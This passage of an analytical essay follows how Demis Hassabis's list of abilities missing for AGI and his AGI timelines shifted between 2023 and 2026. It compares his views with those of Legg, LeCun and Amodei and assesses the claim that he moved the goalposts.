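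In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, Hassabis still counted reasoning among the abilities that models lacked. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, he named "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory". Hierarchical planning means dividing a large goal into smaller ones and planning each at its own level of detail. He also said models were strong at some tasks but surprisingly weak at others, and he wanted their performance to be more even. He wanted them to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

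Legg did not revise his date. Fortune (2025) reported that his median forecast for AGI had been 2028 for decades. He made that forecast before today's chatbots existed, so he cannot have based it on their weaknesses. The date and the list of gaps are therefore largely separate claims.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". In December 2024, he had given Axios a figure of two or three. His examples in Davos were continual learning, better memory, a more efficient context window, and "better long-term reasoning and planning". He accepted that models could already make short-term plans, and he now described reasoning as needing to work over longer periods rather than as missing altogether.

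He had also softened his main claim. In early 2024 he had called large models necessary but probably insufficient. Now he was sure that AGI would need them, and was unsure only whether they were "a key component or the only component". When pressed, he still leaned towards thinking that a big new idea was needed.

### The exchange at Davos

Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, grouped Hassabis with Yann LeCun because both denied that today's language models were close to human-level intelligence. But only LeCun thought the whole approach was wrong. He argued that language models had succeeded "because language is easy", whereas the physical world is hard. This, he said, was why a model could pass the bar exam but nobody had a domestic robot. An agent has to predict the consequences of its actions before it can plan, and LeCun did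 not believe it could learn to predict them from text alone. He had left Meta two months earlier to found a company that develops world models from video, so he had a commercial interest in this argument.

Hassabis partly agreed with LeCun. He told Kantrowitz that world models would be essential for planning over long periods in the real world. But he expected to combine them with Gemini in a single model, while LeCun wanted to start from something else.

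Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the opposite position from LeCun. A year earlier he had predicted that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of his session with Hassabis, he still thought the prediction would turn out to be close. He expected models that were good at programming and AI research to help build their successors, so each generation would arrive sooner. He said models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Chip manufacturing and training time would slow progress, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer than a few years.

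Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman of OpenAI considered AGI poorly defined and wished everyone could agree that the field had already gone past it. Hassabis replied that AGI had always had a scientific definition and should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also suggested that a company close to AGI would have little reason to bother with advertising.

Hassabis replied to Amodei that programming and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can verify the output, while a chemist may have to make a new compound and test it, which takes longer. He thought coming up with the question or the theory was harder still, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might stand in the way. He kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and did not know whether AI could improve itself without a person in the loop.

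The two men therefore disagreed partly about who would find the missing ingredients. If models can do AI research, they may fill the gaps themselves, and a list of gaps is then a poor guide to how long AGI will take. Some sceptics hold the opposite view, that models built on current architectures may be unable even to invent the architectures that would replace them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as an especially strong form of the case against scaling. Hassabis stood between these positions. In May he told Axios that he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents made engineers much more productive but systems did not yet improve on their own.

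### Search as one ingredient among several

In February 2024 Hassabis bet that the final AGI system would have planning search on top of a large model. He was more cautious later at Davos, when Kantrowitz asked him whether a system with many hard-coded parts could count as AGI. Hassabis said he was very interested in hybrid systems such as AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, and thought that they "could be possible".

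Hassabis sounded surer two months later, in March 2026, when he wrote that the combination of Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialized tools would "prove to be critical for AGI". He was writing for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory, so he had reason to give it credit. He also wrote that Gemini already used some of AlphaGo's techniques, so it is unclear how much search he thought developers still had to add.

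His account of DeepMind's early years suggests that he uses "planning" broadly. In a June 2026 conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published, he recalled the laboratory's first big success, DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. He said that deep learning found the patterns and that reinforcement learning on top of it served to "make the decisions and do the planning". But DQN had no tree search; it estimated the value of each available action and usually took the one with the highest estimate. In that broad sense, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning already has a planner.

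The same month, *From AGI to ASI*, whose 14 authors include Legg and Hutter, listed search among the things developers had already added. Genewein and colleagues described the current recipe as pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval, tools and test-time scaling. Under test-time scaling they included both written reasoning and "more structured search through sampled generations". They reported a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe was not enough for human-level AGI, and named near-unlimited context, continual learning, and robust decisions in interactive environments as the missing ingredients.

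This claim is stronger than Hassabis's in one respect. Hassabis requires an AGI to match the greatest scientists and artists. Genewein and colleagues require only a median person's ability on most cognitive tasks, and they thought the recipe fell short even of that. But they cited no survey to support the consensus, and Amodei did not share it. Their evidence on decision-making came from BALROG and LMAct, two benchmarks from late 2024 that long predate GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

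They also had doubts about brute-force search. They wrote that giving it more computation fails on virtually everything except toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, for example with learned estimates of value. This is close to Hassabis's earlier point that a better model needs a smaller search. On this view, the quality of the model matters at least as much as the search program around it.

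### Shorter timelines

Hassabis changed his predicted dates for general intelligence more often than he changed his list. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives the April, June and October figures below. The others come from his interviews with Kantrowitz and Axios.

| When he spoke | Time to AGI | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
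| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2029–2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site QbitAI, presented this as a change of heart, with Hassabis's estimate shortening steadily from five to ten years, to three to five, to two to three. If the series starts in January 2025, however, the forecast date moved later and then came back to about where it had been. The January 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile, because a 50% chance by the end of the decade is more optimistic than "five to ten years" sounds. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, noted that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. But his estimate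 clearly shortened during 2026, and Hassabis confirmed this, saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

Hassabis explained to Axios in May that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to agents that were starting to work. 澎湃新闻 linked the October date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Better drug design may be a good reason to expect much from AI, but it does not show that a model can learn continually or plan for ten years. Neither 澎湃新闻 nor Kanchwala reports that Hassabis considered either problem solved.

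His job had changed by then, and in September he was chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). He, Legg and James Manyika, a Google president, direct the new institute, which publishes essays on AGI. According to its launch essay, AI systems still failed at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

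Legg's own forecast is for a lower standard. On his scale, as described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

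Minimal AGI is close to the standard Legg described to Patel in 2023, when he proposed looking for anything that people can typically do and the machine cannot. The lower standard is therefore not a retreat, but it does mean that he and Hassabis are forecasting different events. Hassabis's AGI, which must be capable of work like Einstein's, corresponds to Legg's full AGI. In December 2025, Legg forecast full AGI for the early 2030s, so Hassabis, long the more cautious of the two, now appears to expect it sooner.

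### The changing list

| Missing ability | 2023–24 | January 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes | Over long periods |
| Planning | Yes | Hierarchical | Over long periods |
| Search | Yes | – | As part of a combination |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better context windows | Yes | – | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Failures at basic tasks |
| World models for planning | Yes | – | Yes |
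| Continual learning | As part of memory | – | Yes, named first |
| Asking new questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dashes mean little, because the January 2025 column rests on one interview, in which Hassabis introduced his list with "things like". He did the same at Davos. An open-ended list is hard to refute, because he can add an item without admitting he had left it out. But by 2026 he had dropped none of the items from 2023 and 2024. He had changed their order and added qualifications such as "long-term".

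### Progress or room for any outcome

The new order fits what models had learned to do. Hassabis qualified "reasoning" and "planning" after reasoning models had become strong at mathematics and begun to rival classical planners. He moved continual learning, a problem he had written about in 2017, to the top when researchers had solved it only in small experiments. He also thought fewer breakthroughs were needed than before. These changes are roughly what we would expect if developers were working through a fixed list.

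Some of the timing fits less well. Hassabis still listed reasoning among the missing capabilities four months after o1 was released. Between January 2025 and January 2026, his forecast date for general intelligence moved further away, even though the number of breakthroughs he said were needed fell. He has not said which of the "two or three" breakthroughs the field had made.

The charge of moving the goalposts is weakest on the definition of AGI, where people make it most often. In early 2024, before language models solved Erdős problems, Hassabis called asking the right question the hardest part of science. His later dismissal of those solutions at Davos as far from true invention fits that earlier view, though he could seem to be raising the bar just as models reached it. His requirement that AGI match all human cognitive abilities has not changed either.

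The charge is stronger on what "insufficient" means. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that when he talks about scaling up, "that also involves innovation". Genewein and colleagues likewise classed continual learning and longer context as evolutions of the current approach, not a new paradigm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that scaling is enough as including incremental improvements to the architecture. If a future Gemini reached AGI with a memory that updated itself, Hassabis could call the memory the missing breakthrough, and his opponents could call it an incremental improvement. The phrase "a key component or the only component" covers both outcomes and rules out only the one LeCun predicts.

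Planning has a similar problem, because Hassabis never said how long a plan must be. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a week to four years, the length of the degree in his example, in a little over two years. But finishing an assigned task of any length is different from deciding that a degree is worth taking, and Hassabis has not said which he would accept.

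DeepMind built its reputation on search and also sells language models, so its leaders have reason to present both as essential and to claim that language models are nearly enough but need something more. Hassabis has backed his view with resources, which is some evidence that he means it. In a transcript on Versolexis, he tells the broadcaster Hannah Fry that about half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expects AGI to need both. He described the same split in February 2024.

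Progress in language models therefore explains the changes to the list of missing abilities better than evasion by the forecasters does, but the claim that language models are insufficient is now too vague to test as a whole. Continual learning has the clearest standard of any item on the list, because Hassabis wants experience to change the model itself. He would be wrong that this is necessary if a system that kept good notes but never changed its weights met his definition of AGI.
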